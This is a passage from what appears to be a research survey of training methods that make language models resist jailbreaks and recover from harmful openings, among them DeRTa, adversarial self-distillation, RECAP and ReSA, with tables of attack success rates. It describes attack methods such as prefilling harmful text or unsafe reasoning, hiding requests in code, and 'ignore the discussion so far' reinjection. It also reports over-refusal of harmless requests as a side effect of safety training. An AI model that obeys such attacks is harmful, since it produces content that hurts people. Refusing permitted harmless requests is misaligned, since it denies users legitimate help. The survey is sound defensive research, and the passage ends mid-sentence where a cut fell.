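The first part is much the same as Qi and colleagues' loss, except that k can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second, called reinforced transition optimisation, raises the probability that the next word is "sorry" at every position t in the harmful answer. A 200-token answer therefore gives the model 200 examples of turning back, while the first part gives it one. Again, the model never learns to predict the harmful tokens.

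Even a small chance of turning back at each token would add up over a response. A model with a 5% chance at every token would write 60 harmful tokens without turning back only 4.6% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues used 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests, with refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and harmful answers from a Llama model they had deliberately made unsafe. They graded the replies by hand. The table shows results for the two parts separately on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. CodeAttack hides the request in a program that the model has to complete. The text-completion attack removes the chat formatting, so the model continues a document instead of answering a user.

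| Training | CodeAttack | PAIR | Hand-written jailbreaks | Cipher | Text completion | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals from the first word | 86% | 76% | 41% | 51.5% | 95% | 74% |
| Harmful openings | 88% | 78% | 35.5% | 21.5% | 25% | 36% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28% | 36% | 6.5% | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Both (DeRTa) | 21.5% | 24% | 1.5% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Training on harmful openings alone helped a lot against text completion but not at all against CodeAttack or PAIR. In CodeAttack, the harmful content appears only as the model fills in the program, and Yuan and colleagues show a case where the DeRTa model wrote the harmless start of the code and then stopped. The harmful answers in the training data don't explain the gain by themselves, because DPO on the same pairs of safe and harmful answers still left CodeAttack with an 87.5% success rate.

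DeRTa cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over the six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%, while average helpfulness fell only from 81.9 to 81.4. Applied to Meta's own chat version of the model, it cut the average ASR from 34.9% to 2.2%, and helpfulness fell by about two points. Because a late refusal could follow harmful content, Yuan and colleagues also tried counting a response as a failure if it contained any harmful step. The average ASR rose only to 9.5%.

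A model trained to write "sorry" and turn back may also refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal on XSTest was 18.8% with ordinary safety training and 64.0% with this method. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest prompts, so the model had already been trained on very similar questions.

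### Correcting the model's own harmful replies

Recovery examples and DeRTa both use harmful text that another model wrote in advance. Under attack, the model being defended may go wrong in different words. *Adversarial self-distillation* (ASD), which Akhondzadeh and colleagues published in October 2026, trains on the harmful replies that the model writes itself. Its student and teacher start each round as the same model. One round goes as follows:

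1. Run several kinds of attack against the current model on 100 HarmBench requests, and keep the prompts that succeed. Drop any request that the model answers harmfully when asked plainly.
2. Have the student write four replies to an attacked request x̃, each up to 256 tokens long.
3. Score each reply against the clean request x with StrongREJECT's grader, and discard those that aren't harmful.
4. Give a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, the clean request followed by the student's harmful reply. At every position, record the probabilities it assigns to the next token.
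5. Update the student so that its own probabilities at those positions move towards the teacher's.
6. Do the same on ordinary prompts from UltraChat, with student and teacher seeing the same prompt, to limit drift.

At the end of the round, the student becomes the new teacher, and the attacks start again. With pₜ for the student's next-token distribution after the first t − 1 tokens of its reply and qₜ for the teacher's, the loss is

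loss = average of KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) over harmful replies + λ · average of KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) over ordinary replies

Suppose that after a compliant opening, the student assigns probability 0.9 to the next harmful word and 0.1 to a word that starts a refusal, while the teacher assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence at that token is 0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.7), or about 0.79, and it falls to zero if the student's probabilities come to match the teacher's. SFT on a refusal has no loss term for this position, because a refusal doesn't begin with the compliant opening.

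ASD resembles the on-policy consistency training of Han and colleagues, in which a frozen teacher also receives the clean request and the student's reply. But ASD updates its attacks and teacher after each round, corrects only harmful replies, and compares the two models over the teacher's 100 most likely tokens instead of only the token the student generated.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides some separate evidence for using the student's own replies. Its teacher had learned safety during pretraining, and its student, a model of the same size, had not. Training the student on its own replies brought it closest to the teacher's robustness. Training it on the teacher's replies could leave it less robust than ordinary safety training did. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not run the equivalent comparison for ASD, so their results don't show how much of its effect comes from using the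 student's own replies.

### What the propositions guarantee

Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove three propositions. The first covers the case where the training loss does not depend on the model's predictions after a compliant opening w. Two models can then have exactly the same loss even though one always recovers from w and the other never does. Their ordinary refusal rates differ by no more than the chance of reaching w, which was 1% in the example at the start of this section.

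Some methods, such as distributional adversarial training (DAT), also make a known harmful answer less likely. At each point in that answer, the loss lowers the probability of one particular next word. That probability can move to a refusal or to a different harmful wording, and the loss is the same either way.

The third concerns ASD itself. Let K be the KL divergence between everything the student might write after w under attack and everything the teacher might write after w given the clean request. Then

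|student's recovery probability − teacher's recovery probability| ≤ √(K / 2)

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much an event's probability can differ between two distributions. Here the event is that the finished reply refuses. If K is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.10, so if the teacher recovers 95% of the time, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. If K is 2, the limit is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

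K sums the divergence over all remaining tokens, so the guarantee is hard to obtain. With 200 tokens left, an average divergence of 0.01 per token gives a K of 2. To bring K down to 0.02, the average would have to be 0.0001.

The actual training loss doesn't establish that K is small, because it averages over the tokens of a reply instead of adding them up, leaves out replies the grader labels harmless, and lumps together all tokens outside the teacher's top 100. The first two propositions are also limited because they assume that a model's prediction after one opening can change without affecting its prediction after another, whereas a real network uses the same weights for both. Lyu and colleagues trained a model only on harmful openings, but it also resisted most later insertions, which shows that training can change a model's behavior in contexts the loss doesn't cover.

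### When the teacher can't turn back either

The bound keeps the student close to even a bad teacher. If the teacher recovers 5% of the time and K is 0.02, the student recovers at most 15% of the time. This is a concern because the first teacher is an ordinary chat model, and Qi and colleagues found that such models are safe for only a few tokens. However, the teacher has the advantage of seeing the request without the attack. For Llama, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also told it that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

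Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, measured this weakness directly in a related method for reasoning models. The student writes the first t tokens of a reply to a harmful request, and the teacher, given extra safety instructions, finishes it. The *teacher rescue rate*, the share of finished replies that are safe, dropped steeply as t grew. They therefore cut off training replies at the greatest length where the rate stays above a threshold, and allow longer replies as the student improves. ASD has no such check on its 256-token replies, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues list measuring teacher reliability as future work.

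Another problem is that the extra instructions change how likely the teacher is to use words unrelated to safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for over 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, and 71% of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. Many were punctuation or common words. When Liu, Sun and colleagues trained only on the words that mark a turn towards refusal, about 2% of all tokens, the models became safer and reasoned better than when trained on every token. In ASD, this problem seems more likely for Llama than for Qwen, whose teacher had no added instruction.

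*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a simpler check, the *teacher flip rate*, which is the share of harmful requests for which the added instructions change the teacher's answer from unsafe to safe. But the teacher writes that answer from the beginning, so the flip rate measures whether the teacher can start safely. A teacher could score well without being able to correct a reply that has already become unsafe.

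Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that their trained student recovered more often than its first teacher. The bound allows this but gives no reason to expect it. The improvement may be partly because each round's student becomes the next teacher, so small gains can accumulate.

### Attack success after ASD

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the models on 100 JailbreakBench requests that were not used in training. LAT stands for latent adversarial training. Inpainting again uses prompts from a diffusion model.

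| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, resampled | Inpainting | Best-of-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% |
| DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% |
| DAT, then ASD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| LAT | 11% | 56% | 0% | 4% | 92% | 96% |
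| DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% |
| ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% |

Best-of-all ASR is far lower for ASD than for DAT on both models, but on Qwen nearly all of the difference comes from PAIR. Without PAIR, Qwen's best-of-all ASR would be between 11% and 19% for DAT and 11% or 12% for ASD. The two research groups' results also differ most on PAIR. Hu and colleagues had measured an ASR of 0% for PAIR and a best-of-all ASR of 18% on the same DAT model. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a much stronger version of PAIR, which succeeded on 92% of requests against the original Qwen model, compared with 45% in the earlier tests.

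ASD also trained on all the attacks in the table, apart from resampling on Qwen, whereas DAT trained on diffusion prompts and altered embeddings. The tests used new requests with the same kinds of attack, so these results are weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks. The Llama figure also probably makes ASD look a little better than it is. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest best-of-all ASR on the test requests. That ASR was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth. Each setting had only one training run.

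On Llama, three rounds of SFT on the teacher's refusals brought best-of-all ASR down to 2%, so the low ASR doesn't show that self-distillation beats SFT. The SFT model refused almost every safe XSTest question, and ASD also greatly increases over-refusal.

### What the models write after a compliant opening

The continuation test comes closer to measuring recovery. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took 59 harmful answers that the original Qwen model had given to 30 requests. They gave each trained model the plain request and the first 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens of one of these answers, then sampled eight continuations. A program sorted the continuations into harmful answers, explicit refusals, deflections (harmless text without a refusal) and broken output, such as a reply that stopped at once or repeated one token.

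Without a prefill, both the DAT model and the ASD model almost always refused. With an eight-token prefill, the DAT model no longer refused directly, while the ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases. The ASD model refused or deflected more often than the DAT model at every length tested, though the gap narrowed as the prefill grew. In one case, the prefill offered a script for secretly tracking people, and the ASD model continued by writing that it was only joking and that this was illegal. The DAT model rarely gave a harmful answer either, but it mostly broke down instead of recovering, in one case repeating a single Chinese word over and over.

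On Llama, the advantage was much less clear. After eight tokens, the DAT model explicitly refused 16% of the time and the ASD model 6%, and both gave harmful answers 9% of the time. After 16 tokens, the DAT model gave harmful answers 11% of the time and the ASD model 13%. DAT again produced a lot of broken output, but these figures don't show that ASD made Llama safer after a compliant opening. The test stopped at 16 tokens, while Qi and colleagues used 40 and Zhang and colleagues used hundreds.

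Some of the grading is doubtful. One request asked for a post encouraging gambling addicts to take out payday loans. The ASD model's continuation argued that they should never do so, but the grader counted it as harmful.

### One refusal or many

DAT also produces far more repetitive refusals than ASD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies to each of the 100 plain harmful requests. The DAT-trained Qwen model gave only 268 distinct replies out of 100,000, and 99.66% of its replies were the same string. The original model gave 99,699 distinct replies, and the ASD-trained model gave 99,981. On Llama, the most common reply made up 99.74% of the total after DAT and 4.75% after ASD.

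To see how training had changed the models, they compared the probabilities that each trained model and the original model assigned to a fixed set of texts. The table gives the average change in log-probability per token for Qwen, over at most the first 16 tokens of each text.

| Training | The model's own usual refusals | Other models' refusals | Generic refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
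| DAT | +4.03 | −32.8 | −45.5 | −105.8 |
| ASD | +1.04 | +1.59 | +0.75 | −0.83 |

DAT made its own refusal more likely and every other refusal practically impossible, while ASD made all three kinds of refusal more likely. ASD also lowered the log-probability of harmful answers by 0.83 per token, which makes a 16-token text about 600,000 times less likely, though DAT lowered it much more.

Training on one fixed refusal rewards this narrowing, which may also be why the DAT model broke down after a prefill. A compliant opening rules out the usual refusal, and training has made nearly every other sensible continuation very unlikely. Akhondzadeh and colleagues consider both results consistent with their theory but not a direct test of it.

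However, a model can have a low ASR without varied refusals. The Qwen model that received DAT first and then two rounds of ASD had the lowest best-of-all ASR in the study, at 1%. It was also the most repetitive, with 99.89% of its replies identical and only 77 distinct. This was because its first teacher was the DAT model and ASD taught it to keep refusing in the same words.

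## Combining these methods with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

Developers rarely use a jailbreak prompt in only one kind of training. Most chat models go through SFT and then preference training, reinforcement learning or both, and developers can use the same prompt at each stage with a different training signal. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can choose to train that reasoning too.

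### One attacked prompt, three training signals

Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a con artist reads out a scam email, and the model writes one that would work as a real scam. In SFT, the developer pairs this prompt with a written response, perhaps a scene that cuts away before the email. SFT can teach a response the model would almost never give on its own. This helps later stages because reinforcement learning can reward only replies the model writes. If the model handles the prompt safely once in a thousand tries and the developer samples 16 replies, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one is safe. If SFT first raises the safe share to 20%, the chance is 97%.

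A preference pair adds a rejected reply to the safe response used in SFT. The developer can use the model's own scam email as the rejected reply, y⁻, so that training directly discourages the mistake the model makes. Pairs can also rank one safe reply above another, such as the cut-away scene above a flat refusal, which an SFT dataset can't do because it contains only responses to imitate. With DPO, the pair stays fixed while the model changes, so the model may learn to avoid that particular email and write a different scam email instead.

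In reinforcement learning, the model generates new replies to the prompt throughout training, and a judge or reward model scores them. Any safe reply earns the reward, so training doesn't push the model toward the dataset's phrasing. Training also targets the model's current failures, and the training signal disappears once every reply to a prompt gets the same score. However, the reward is only as good as the judge, and an attack that disguises the request from the model may also disguise it from the judge.

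Training only on harmful prompts would teach the model to refuse too much, so developers add harmless prompts that look harmful. They also add general data to preserve the model's other abilities. The quality of the safety data also matters. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that replacing the refusals in a general SFT dataset with WildJailbreak improved the HarmBench result by 85% relative to the original dataset.

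### Llama 2's pipeline

*Llama 2* (2023) describes all of these stages for Meta's chat models. Annotators wrote attack prompts that combined a topic, such as fraud or medical advice, with a technique, such as role-play, misspelling or a false premise. They also wrote the safe responses, which were supposed to address any immediate danger, explain the risks and then offer further information if possible. Meta collected only a few thousand of these demonstrations before switching entirely to RLHF, because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators'.

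For RLHF, annotators wrote attack prompts, compared several of the model's replies to each one and picked the safest. Meta trained a separate safety reward model on these choices, then reused the prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model generated its own replies.

The last step, *context distillation*, resembled later consistency training. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an attack, recorded the model's reply, and trained the model to give that reply without the instruction. This helped most on prompts the model had handled badly, but it could make replies vague on prompts the model already handled well. Meta therefore kept a new reply only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

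Meta also tested how much safety data to use. It trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings would be. Refusals of harmless requests also became more common. They remained at about 0.05% on ordinary prompts but were much more frequent on 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

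In a separate test with human attackers, successful attacks on the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour over several rounds of attacks and retraining. A skilled attacker therefore needed over two hours for each success, up from about 33 minutes.

### What developers have disclosed since

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained these two open models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as OpenAI's o4-mini but generally did worse on tests of the hierarchy itself, so resisting jailbreaks doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the hierarchy. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists safety scores after SFT, after DPO and for the final model, so readers can see when in training a model became safer or less safe.

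Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is much more specific about the data. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained two teacher models from the same pretrained model, one for skills such as coding and one for safety and general alignment. It then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model learns from the teachers' predictions on its own replies.

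Reflection first trained the safety teacher with SFT on plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look harmful. In each round, it trained a model, searched for harmful prompts that the model complied with and harmless ones that it refused, and added them to the next round's data. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the final SFT set. Some were conversations in which the assistant had already said something harmful. Reflection trained only on the last turn of these, so the model learned to recover from the harmful content rather than to write it.

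In the reinforcement learning stage, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reflection dropped the tasks that the SFT model already handled reliably. A judge can miss the same disguise as the model, so for jailbreaks it also received the original request behind the attack. This made it more accurate when the attack encoded the request or hid it among innocent questions.

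Reflection saw the same pattern in each version of Beam. Reinforcement learning made the teacher safer but less helpful, and the merger partly reversed both changes. For the released model, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms. The merger then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised answers by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusals by about 3.5% and lowered answers by about 1.6%. The five-to-one ratio is a plausible cause of the extra caution, but model size also mattered. In earlier tests with the same data and recipe, a 501-billion-parameter teacher refused about half as many harmless requests as a 100-billion-parameter one, though it also handled slightly fewer harmful requests correctly.

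### Rewarding recovery from unsafe reasoning

An attacker can also prefill the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Peng, Chen and colleagues tested how strongly reasoning models follow an opening they did not write. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and had larger models continue from there. With this opening, the share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 72% to 35%.

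Continuing a safer model's reasoning usually made a model's answers safer. The smallest model went from 14% to 51% safe answers when it continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. But Qwen3-4B, which was already safe 95% of the time, fell to 84% when it did the same. The models tended to take on the quality of the reasoning they received, whether it was better or worse than their own.

Their training method, RECAP, targets this weakness by starting the model's reasoning in the wrong direction on half of the safety prompts. For a harmful request, the opening is unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model. For a harmless request that looks harmful, it is reasoning from a model that Peng and colleagues deliberately made too cautious. The model being trained continues the reasoning and writes an answer, and the reward depends only on the prompt and that answer. To earn a high reward,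 the model has to abandon the reasoning it was given.

Peng and colleagues made the unsafe openings by sampling five pieces of reasoning for each harmful prompt and keeping one that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. If none qualified, they kept the one the classifier scored as least likely to be safe. They cut every opening to 500 words. The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless but easily mistaken for harmful, and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no prefills.

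The method uses DAPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. The model writes 16 replies, and each gets a reward R. A reply's *advantage* is its reward relative to the others:

A = (R − average of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then changes the probability of every token that the model wrote itself:

maximise the average of min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) · A), over the tokens after the prefill

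Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the reply. The clip function limits ρ to between 0.8 and 1.28, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability much further in one update. Suppose four of the 16 replies are safe and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The safe replies have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the tokens in the safe replies more likely.

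DAPO discards a prompt if all 16 replies fail or all 16 succeed. A model that answers a harmful prompt safely 99% of the time would write 16 safe replies 85% of the time, so DAPO would usually discard the prompt. If prefilling a bad opening lowers the safe share to 80%, all 16 replies are safe only 3% of the time. Prefills therefore keep prompts useful for training after the model has learned to handle them without a prefill.

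SFT can also teach this recovery, as Qi and colleagues did by training on refusals that follow a harmful opening. For an SFT baseline in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training examples by continuing harmful reasoning until it reached a safe answer. RECAP doesn't need these written continuations because the model learns to recover through its own attempts, and the reward depends only on whether it succeeds.

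### What RECAP gained

Peng and colleagues trained two open reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning from its R1 model. The first four columns of the table show the share of safe answers, and the last two show the share of helpful answers. Fortress is a set of 500 attack prompts written by experts, with a matching set of harmless prompts.

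| Model and training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| SFT | 73.5% | 57.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| DAPO | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 68.9% | 78.0% | 82.8% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 91.9% | 91.8% |
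| Qwen, original | 68.7% | 49.2% | 34.4% | 57.9% | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| SFT | 85.4% | 59.1% | 70.0% | 74.5% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| DAPO | 99.0% | 80.5% | 77.6% | 67.9% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 80.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

Peng and colleagues report average gains for RECAP over DAPO of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks and 7.8% on over-refusal. These are relative increases, equivalent to about 10.0, 15.1 and 6.4 percentage points. The gain on direct requests comes almost entirely from the test that prefills unsafe reasoning, which closely resembles the training. Without a prefill, the gain is only 1.4 points. The jailbreak result is better evidence because neither WildJailbreak nor Fortress prefills the model's reasoning.

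DAPO was far better than SFT on plain requests but not consistently better on jailbreaks, and it was worse on Fortress for both models. Reinforcement learning on plain harmful prompts seems to have taught the models to handle those prompts very well without teaching them much about disguised ones.

RECAP did not hurt mathematics performance. Over three training runs, Llama averaged 84.3% on MATH-500 with RECAP and 83.1% with DAPO, and it averaged 93.5% with both methods on GSM8K, a set of simpler problems. On AIME 2024, it averaged 72.2% with RECAP and 64.5% with DAPO, but this competition exam has only 30 questions, so the gap is little more than two questions. Qwen's scores differed by less than a percentage point on all three tests. Peng and colleagues don't claim that the prefills improved mathematics performance.

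Human annotators also graded 250 of the answers and rated 92.8% of RECAP's safe, compared with 82.0% of DAPO's. Three automatic judges produced nearly the same figures. The results depend on the reward as well as the prefills. The main runs used a safety classifier's continuous score as the reward. When Peng and colleagues replaced it with a pass-or-fail score, Llama's share of safe answers on Fortress fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, while its XSTest score rose from 91.9% to 95.2%.

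### How many prefills, and how long

Peng and colleagues varied the prefills on Llama, using only the 2,000 safety prompts and adding bad openings only to the harmful ones.

| Prefills in training | StrongREJECT with unsafe reasoning | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% | 92.0% |
| 25% of harmful prompts | 95.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
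| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 words long | 93.0% | 73.9% | 79.8% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| 300 words | 96.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| 500 words | 98.4% | 83.7% | 83.0% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| 700 words | 97.1% | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% |

Adding prefills to a quarter of the harmful prompts was enough to protect against unsafe reasoning but did almost nothing against jailbreaks. At 100%, the model did slightly worse on jailbreaks than at 75%, probably because it was never trained to start safe reasoning without a prefill. Peng and colleagues chose 50% as the best compromise, though 75% was safer on every test in the table and scored one to four points lower on helpfulness. Longer prefills gave stronger protection up to 500 words, but at 700 the model refused noticeably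 more harmless requests.

None of these runs isolates the effect of the refusing openings on harmless prompts, which are RECAP's most unusual feature. The main experiment used them and the ablations did not, but they also differed in other ways, including the mathematics problems.

The content of the opening mattered more than its length. In another comparison, training on unsafe openings raised the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 63% to 90%, while training on safe openings lowered it to 34%. When an opening is already safe, the model earns the reward by following it, without learning to reason safely. Unsafe openings from a small Llama model trained Qwen3-4B about as well as those from a Qwen model, so a developer could write one set and use it for several models.

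### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Peng and colleagues also designed two attacks against the habit that RECAP teaches. One replaces all of the model's reasoning with unsafe text, so the model can't reconsider before it answers. Under this attack, the Llama model gave safe answers to 98% of StrongREJECT's requests after RECAP and 70% after DAPO. For Qwen, the figures were 96% and 73%. The other attack lets the model correct itself, then tells it to ignore the discussion so far and inserts the unsafe opening again. After three rounds, the share of safe answers had fallen from 98.7% to 97.4% with RECAP and from 79% to 70% with DAPO.

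These attacks are adaptive in design, but they use ready-made text and don't search for the opening that works best against the trained model. Attacks on the prompt were more effective. After RECAP, Llama gave unsafe answers to 12% of requests under GCG, 16% under an attack that nests the request in an innocent scenario, and 15% to 21% under three versions of CodeAttack. After DAPO, the corresponding rates were 29%, 39%, and 37% to 48%.

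On WildJailbreak, the RECAP model visibly reconsidered its reasoning in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the model trained with DAPO. When the reasoning began with an unsafe prefill, 69% of the first corrections came after the first quarter of the model's own text, which suggests that it wasn't just reacting to the point where the prefill ended. In one example, the request spelled out a banned gun part in circled letters. Both models decoded the letters, but only the RECAP model's reasoning then addressed whether to help.

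### Reasoning over a written policy

RECAP rewards the final answer without constraining the reasoning. *Deliberative alignment*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, also trains the model on examples of reasoning. The model learns to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and apply them to the request before it answers.

Reflection used a version of this method for Beam's SFT data, and describes how it built each example:

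1. Give a model the safety policy along with a request, and sample several pieces of reasoning with their answers.
2. Have a judge discard those that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.
3. Have another model rewrite the surviving reasoning so that it weighs general principles and doesn't recite the policy.
4. Remove the policy from the prompt, and train on what remains.

Removing the policy forces the model to learn its content, since the model no longer has the text to refer to. Llama 2's context distillation worked the same way, but with a one-line instruction in place of the policy and no reasoning in the target. When a prompt contains a jailbreak, the reasoning gives the model a chance to identify the real request before it answers. The method also makes the developer's choice of targets more consistent, because the same written policy determines when to refuse and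 when to give a partial answer.

A model can still misjudge what a well-disguised prompt is asking for, and so give a harmful answer even though it applies the policy correctly to the request as it understood it. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose checking the answer instead. Their method, ReSA, trains the model to summarise its intended answer in its reasoning, compare that summary with the safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. This relies on harm usually being visible in the answer even when the question disguises it. For example, a plan for forging documents is recognisably harmful even if the request for it was framed as innocent research.

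The training data has to contain harmful summaries, which ordinary chat models refuse to write, so Cao and colleagues generated the answers with Dolphin, an open model without safety training. They had another model summarise the answers and a third explain which rule each one broke. They kept harmful prompts only if a classifier judged the answer unsafe, and harmless prompts only if it judged the answer safe. They also removed examples whose explanation contradicted its own conclusion. Of the final 80,426 examples, 56% were harmless, far more than in Beam's reinforcement learning. For requests about self-harm, the target was a supportive answer rather than a refusal.

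Another variant uses reinforcement learning to reward a safe final answer, a helpful reply to harmless requests, and a safe summary. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The safety results come from HarmBench's classifier and are averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of attack. The last column averages scores on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Training | Safe under PAIR | Safe on average | XSTest answered | General ability |
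|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 65% | 93.6% | 61.9% |
| SFT on WildJailbreak | 69% | 85% | 94.8% | 54.5% |
| ReSA, SFT | 90% | 96% | 97.2% | 59.8% |
| ReSA, reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 57.6% |

The training data included PAIR attacks on the same base model, although the tests used new ones generated against each trained model. The figures also depend on the judge. Llama Guard, another classifier, classified only 70% of the SFT model's answers to PAIR attacks as safe. But the SFT model also resisted TAP, which was not in the training data, much better than the WildJailbreak model did, whichever judge scored the answers.

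*Reasoned Safety Alignment* also compares ReSA with an open reimplementation of deliberative alignment. On PAIR attacks written for another model, the reimplementation gave safe answers 85% of the time, while the ReSA model did so 90% of the time after SFT and 99% after reinforcement learning. All three models answered at least 97% of the safe questions in XSTest. The comparison supports the answer-then-check format, but OpenAI's original method, which used its own models, data and policies, might have done better.

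ReSA's reasoning can contain the outline of a harmful answer. Users of a hosted model see only the text after the check, but anyone who runs an open model can also read the reasoning. Rewarding safe summaries during reinforcement learning reduces this problem. A model that no longer drafts the harmful answer has less to check, so part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from recognising the disguised request earlier, as deliberative alignment tries to do.

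Other teams are applying reinforcement learning directly to the safety of reasoning models. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B-Thinking with rewards for several separate aspects of safety raised the share of WildJailbreak prompts it handled safely from 84% to 100%.

### What later training does to earlier safety training

The order of the stages matters because companies often train a chat model further for mathematics, medicine or some other task. Qi and colleagues showed that a few training steps on harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

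In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) examined two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. The smaller one, based on Qwen, gave harmful answers to 45% of JailbreakBench's plain requests. Adding examples of refusals to the prompt cut this rate to 23%, and cut the rate on another set of harmful requests from 29% to 1%. The model could therefore still refuse, even though it had rarely needed to during its reasoning training. The same examples lowered its GSM8K score from 92% to 81%.

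Li and colleagues propose that reasoning masks the older safety behaviour without erasing it. To test this, they removed the weights that mattered most for reasoning, except those that also mattered for safety. Both models became clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference. This fits their explanation, but other readings are possible. They used data built from AdvBench to choose which safety weights to keep, and AdvBench was also one of their two test sets. A model that reasons badly may also give less useful answers to harmful requests. And as Li and colleagues note, DeepSeek's distilled models did not start from safety-trained models, so the experiment is better evidence about a model's latent ability to refuse than about the loss of earlier safety training.

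*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support for masking. It found that three of DeepSeek's distilled models were much safer on WildJailbreak when they answered immediately, with reasoning turned off. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the models must have retained some ability to refuse.

This isn't true of all reasoning models, however. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives attack success rates on 224 Korean attack prompts with and without reasoning:

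| Model | ASR without reasoning | ASR with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

Reasoning nearly tripled the rate for A.X K2, made almost no difference to Qwen3.5, and made GLM-5.1 considerably safer. The effect seems to depend on whether the developer's safety training covered the reasoning as well as the answer. RECAP, deliberative alignment and ReSA each try to ensure that it covers both.

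### Restoring safety without losing the new skill

Repeating the original safety training is the obvious remedy, but it can damage the skill that the later training added. Li and colleagues' method, SafeReAct, therefore takes its target from the model itself. They make a copy of the model without the reasoning weights and give it each harmful request with a reminder to avoid harmful content. With h for the activations of the model in training, h_safe for those of the copy and h₀ for those of the model before repair, the two losses are

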